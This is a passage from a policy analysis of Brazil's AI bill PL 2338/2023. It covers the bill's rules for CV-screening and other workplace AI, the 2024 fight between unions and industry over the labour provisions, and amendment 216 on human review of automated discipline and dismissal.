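According to CGI.br, the government's bill also makes the ANPD the source of general guidance and the regulator of any activity that lacks one. It defines this residual role somewhat more broadly than PL 2338/2023, covering "economic and social activities" rather than only "economic activities". This could make it easier to supervise hiring by charities and other non-profit employers. CGI.br treats the government's bill as one about institutions. It would make the enforcement of workers' rights more secure, but the rights would still come from PL 2338/2023.

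### Example: a rejected applicant asks why

Suppose a clothing chain licenses software that ranks CVs and advertises ten jobs. Nine hundred people apply. The software scores each applicant, and a recruiter reads the top 60 CVs. One applicant is ranked 380th, receives a standard rejection and asks why.

The system is high-risk because it screens candidates.

The vendor should have tested the software, taken measures against bias and completed an impact assessment before selling it. It must give the chain enough information to interpret the scores, but does not have to hand over its source code. Article 6 does not clearly exempt the vendor from answering the applicant directly. In practice, the applicant would write to the chain, since she may not know who the vendor is.

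The chain should have told applicants that it uses AI and how to exercise their rights. It must also keep its own records and check whether the rankings disadvantage particular groups. It may also need its own impact assessment, depending on how one reads the market wording in article 25. Now it has to explain the result, free of charge and in plain language. "Other candidates were a better fit" would hardly be enough. A useful answer would be that the software lowered the applicant's score because of a two-year gap in employment and a lack of experience with tills. The vendor could keep the exact formula secret.

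The applicant replies that she spent the two years caring for a baby and that the software missed her experience working on a till. She can contest the score and ask for a person to read her CV. She can demand a proper review, but not the job. The chain might object that reviewing 840 unread CVs would take disproportionate effort, but reading the CV of one person who complained would take a few minutes.

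If the software regularly marks down people whose gap in employment came from raising children, it may disadvantage women even though the rule looks neutral. The bill treats this as indirect discrimination only if the rule is also abusive or unlawful, and the chain would dispute that it is. Once the chain notices the pattern, it should alert the vendor and the authorities under article 25.

If the chain refuses to answer, she can complain to the ANPD or sue. Under the current law she would start with article 20 of the LGPD. The chain would probably reply that a recruiter made the decision, and her best response would be that no recruiter ever saw her CV.

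## The dispute between business and labour over worker protection

The bill protects workers in two places. The employment clause gives people rights against particular systems, such as software that ranks their CVs, and a separate section on the protection of work deals with AI's effects on jobs in general. The employment clause doesn't help a translator whose employer replaces her with translation software, because that software doesn't recruit, evaluate or dismiss anyone. Only the separate section addresses her situation, and it gives tasks to public authorities, not directly to employers.

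Zanatta and Rielli describe the rules for workers as one point of tension in the second half of 2024. They place CUT and Fenadados, a federation of data-processing workers' unions, on one side, and CNI and FIESP, the São Paulo state industry federation, on the other.

### The work provisions in mid-2024

In the June draft, the section consisted of one short article, Article 56. It required the CRIA, a council for cooperation between regulators, to write guidelines with the Ministry of Labour. The guidelines had four aims, none of which concerned mass layoffs.

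CUT's lawyer, Carlos Coninck Júnior, asked for stronger worker protection at the Senate AI committee's hearing on 2 July, which Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) records verbatim. He called the bill good for the country and ready for a vote, but urged senators to adopt amendment 53 in full. Senator Fabiano Contarato had proposed it, and Gomes had accepted part of it. Coninck said the amendment would make every body in the SIA responsible for protecting work, promote union participation instead of merely "valuing" collective agreements, and favour retraining workers over abruptly replacing them. He argued that an economy without jobs has no consumers and cannot be sustainable.

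Two days later, Gomes gave CUT much of what it had asked for. His July text, reproduced in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024), extended the task to all the SIA's authorities and doubled the number of aims to eight. The table compares the July article with the June draft and with Zanatta and Rielli's summary of the text the committee approved in December, where it is Article 58.

| Aim of the guidelines | June 2024 | July 2024 | December 2024 |
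|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce harm to workers, such as job displacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improve health and safety at work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support collective bargaining | Value agreements | Promote bargaining and strengthen unions | Value agreements |
| Train workers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expand employment | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Assess AI's impact on the workforce | No | Yes | Not listed |
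| Curb mass layoffs and extensive replacement by AI | No | Yes | No |
| Guarantee human supervision of automated discipline and dismissal | No | Yes | Not listed |

The July provision on mass layoffs directed the authorities to curb them, especially where there had been no collective bargaining, but did not prohibit them. It also did not define a mass layoff or explain how anyone would prove that AI had caused one. For example, a retailer that closed a call centre after installing a chatbot could blame falling sales. Brazilian employers already have to involve the union before a mass dismissal under a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, though they don't need its consent, so the July text would mainly have added a focus on replacement by AI.

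Still, the July article was stronger than the June one. It called for rules as well as guidelines and mentioned compliance by the whole private sector. The sentence is badly drafted, so it is unclear whether companies would have had to follow those rules and guidelines.

Workers might also have had a role in algorithmic impact assessments. Article 28 of the June draft, in the agenda published by Senado Federal, required companies to involve the affected social groups, depending on the risk and the company's size, though the authorities could simplify or waive this requirement. The article did not name workers, but they would have been an obvious group to consult about software that evaluates staff. In July, Gomes rejected amendments on public participation, the publication of assessments and the use of outside consultants, arguing that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny.

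### What Gomes removed in November

Gomes reversed much of this in his revision of 28 November. Zanatta and Rielli report that he removed the provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Their list of what survived does not include the July aim on automated discipline and dismissal. The revision kept a duty to write guidelines with the Ministry of Labour under four aims.

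These aims are close to those of June, so the November revision mostly undid the gains that unions had made in July. It went further on participation, removing what the June draft had already included in some form. The authorities could still discuss layoffs in their guidelines, since reducing job displacement remains an aim, but they are not required to.

Zanatta and Rielli say Gomes made the cuts at CNI's request, but they don't cite a letter or statement from CNI. They are not neutral, since they write for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that helped draft the original proposal and campaigned for the bill. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, separately blamed the committee's earlier failure to vote on lobbying by CNI and technology firms and on resistance from the right. This supports the claim that CNI had influence, but doesn't show what CNI requested on work.

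Gomes's explanations are more general. He justified other cuts in the November report on the grounds of legal certainty and companies' freedom to organise themselves. At the July hearing he had said it was time to cut bureaucracy and described each draft as a proposal meant to provoke debate and change as the work progressed. He may therefore have seen the July provisions as negotiable from the start, but he could still have chosen which ones to give up based on CNI's requests.

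### Cost, bureaucracy and the breadth of the list

Business objected mainly to the cost. Jean Paul Neumann represented Assespro, a federation of IT business associations with about 3,000 member companies, at the July hearing. He said governance could cost far more than the AI project itself, depending on the system. He argued that small firms would struggle to pay for it, which would favour large ones, and that companies might avoid high-risk fields, leaving Brazil dependent on foreign products. He thought the LGPD, the Civil Code and other laws already reduced the risks, and he preferred a law of general principles.

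Neumann did not estimate the cost of compliance. His figures covered the cost of training large models, which had reached almost US$200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An employer that licenses CV-screening software has no comparable expense, though it might have to pay specialists to assess the software.

Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede took the opposite view at the same hearing. She said a European Commission study of the EU's AI Act had found that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. By her account, the extra cost would be close to zero in sectors that already had similar obligations and 5% to 10% elsewhere. She also pointed to the bill's easier terms for small firms. Her figures may be too low for Brazil, since ITS Rio found a much larger share of potentially high-risk tools in its Brazilian sample. Neither speaker had an estimate for Brazilian employers.

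Coninck responded to the call for a law of principles by arguing that such a law would have no practical effect. The argument is strong for hiring, because a rejected applicant can use a specific right to an explanation but would find it much harder to enforce a general commitment to transparency.

Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecoms operators as employers, preferred self-regulation. He said his industry could write a code in about four months, while regulators sometimes took more than two years to approve a rule. Guedes replied to such proposals by saying that private codes were no longer enough to prevent harm. Speed is an advantage when software changes several times a year. But under self-regulation, employers would write the rules for their own hiring and management tools, and workers would have no guaranteed say.

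The IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, shared business's complaint about complexity. It described the July text as an extremely complex model and favoured principles combined with quick enforcement.

Companies also objected that the high-risk list was too broad. Gomes made a concession in July by adding the reference to the likelihood and severity of harm. He said he wanted to avoid putting whole sectors under the stricter rules.

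The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a Washington think tank that took part in the Senate's debate, proposed a rebuttable presumption, under which a listed system would count as high-risk unless the company showed otherwise. The reasoned petition in the June draft was similar.

A rebuttable presumption of high risk would help employers whose tools do little harm, such as a small shop with a simple CV filter. It might also help workers, because an employer that had to rebut it before a regulator would have to give reasons others could check, instead of deciding privately that its filter is low-risk. Workers would gain much less if companies could rebut the presumption in their own files.

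### The attempt to delete the work provisions

Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the provisions on work. According to Zanatta and Rielli, he argued that the provisions created "excessive bureaucracy and regulations that could hinder adoption". Gomes rejected his amendments.

The argument would have been stronger against the July text, which referred to binding rules and the private sector. By December, the article only provided for public bodies to write guidelines. Companies could reasonably worry that regulators would later treat the guidelines as requirements, but the article itself did not require employers to file, pay for or change anything.

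When Gomes presented the final text on 5 December, he emphasised the support of FIESP, the banking federation Febraban, the health-sector confederation CNSaúde and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. Zanatta and Rielli, who report this, do not mention CNI among the supporters. FIESP had opposed the unions on these provisions, so its support fits the theory that the November cuts won over some employers. However, this is Gomes's account of other organisations' views, and as rapporteur he had an interest in showing broad agreement.

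Febraban's support is even weaker evidence about the work provisions, because the banks had another reason to be satisfied after Gomes took credit scoring off the high-risk list. Coalizão Direitos na Rede had backed the bill in July while asking for changes, so its support in December does not mean that it approved of every cut.

### The engineers' objections

The *Nota Legislativa Relacionada ao PL 2338/2023* from SEESP, the engineers' union in São Paulo state, sets out further objections from the labour side. Consillium, a consultancy, wrote the note in November 2024 and included a list of actions for FNE, the national engineers' federation.

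The first complaint is that unions have no seat in the SIA. The bill partly addresses this, because the CRIA is meant to work with civil society and the July text let the federal government decide the council's detailed membership. One government could therefore include unions and a later one could remove them. A guaranteed seat would matter most when the authorities write the labour guidelines, because the article on those guidelines lists the Ministry of Labour as a partner but no unions.

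The note also criticises the bill for lacking specific rules for digital platforms. It calls for decent working conditions and measures against the illegal practice of professions such as engineering. The employment clause probably covers platforms that vet or rate workers, but it does not set pay, hours or safety standards. The demand about illegal practice is about protecting a licensed profession and has little to do with the algorithmic management of workers such as couriers.

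Its third objection is that the bill does too little to protect workers' existing rights, safety and employability. This is close to CUT's concern about job losses. The note suggests finding a senator to propose a floor amendment, lobbying the Chamber, and demanding annual reports on AI's effects on the labour market.

SEESP's note is more reliable on what the engineers wanted than on what the bill contained. It lists health and safety rules for platforms among the bill's main provisions, then criticises the lack of specific rules for platforms. It also describes the 28 November revision as improving the labour provisions, although Gomes had just removed several of them.

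### Amendment 216

On 5 December, the day the committee approved the bill, Senator Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party tried to restore one of the lost protections. His *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* proposed a fifth aim for article 58, which was to guarantee human review of automated decisions that discipline or dismiss workers. The July text had a nearly identical aim but used "supervision" instead of "review". Costa's wording was safer for workers, because "supervision" need not mean re-examining an individual decision.

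Costa argued that algorithms can be biased or make mistakes, and that people can explain decisions and handle unusual cases. His main example was a hiring system that Amazon abandoned in 2018 because it was biased against women. The example shows why automated decisions about workers need checking, but it concerns recruitment, which his amendment did not cover.

Gomes advised the Senate to reject the amendment, and it lapsed with the other floor amendments. The Senate did not vote on it separately, so the outcome does not show how many senators opposed human review of dismissals.

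Article 6 already gives people a right to human review of decisions by high-risk systems, and the employment clause covers termination. The amendment would have differed in three ways:

- **Discipline.** The amendment covered warnings and suspensions, which the employment clause does not name.
- **Risk level.** The amendment applied to automated discipline and dismissal whether or not the system was high-risk.
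- **Exceptions.** The amendment had none of the limits in articles 6 and 8, such as the possible exemption where human involvement would be disproportionate.

Suppose a warehouse uses software that suspends workers for three days after their third late arrival. The employer might argue that the software isn't high-risk because it only counts clock-ins and doesn't evaluate anyone. Costa's amendment would have covered the suspension either way, provided the software met the bill's definition of AI.

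But the worker could not have relied on the amendment alone to demand a review. It would have added human review to the aims that article 58 sets for guidelines. The authorities would have had to write guidance on it, but an employer that ignored the guidance would not clearly have broken the law. The word "automated" would also have left a loophole like the one in the LGPD, since a manager could approve each suspension.

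To create an enforceable right, Costa would have had to amend article 6 or add worker discipline to the employment clause. Even under his version, a judge or regulator could have used the guidelines to decide what a proper review involves.

### The dispute in the Chamber, 2025–2026

The Chamber's special committee, chaired by Luísa Canziani, planned to hold hearings from June to September 2025, before its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wrote his report. The *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) provided for panels that would allow balanced debate between different points of view.

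Some deputies wanted to discuss business concerns early on. The first hearing request in a list published by Capital Digital (2025) was about the effects of regulation on competitiveness and innovation. It proposed inviting CNI, the Central Bank, the OECD, the export agency ApexBrasil and an AI industry association, but no union. The second was about the difficulties companies would face in meeting the bill's technical and legal obligations. The requests do not show who spoke at the hearings or what Ribeiro concluded.

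Ribeiro has apparently not published his report, so there is no official Chamber draft that changes the employment clause or article 58. The July text and amendment 216 already contain wording that the unions could propose. CNI has less reason to reopen the article on work, since the November revision removed the parts most likely to lead to new obligations for employers.

The procedure favours whichever side is content with the Senate's text. The Senate can reject the Chamber's changes, so a side that wanted to change the worker provisions would need to persuade both houses.
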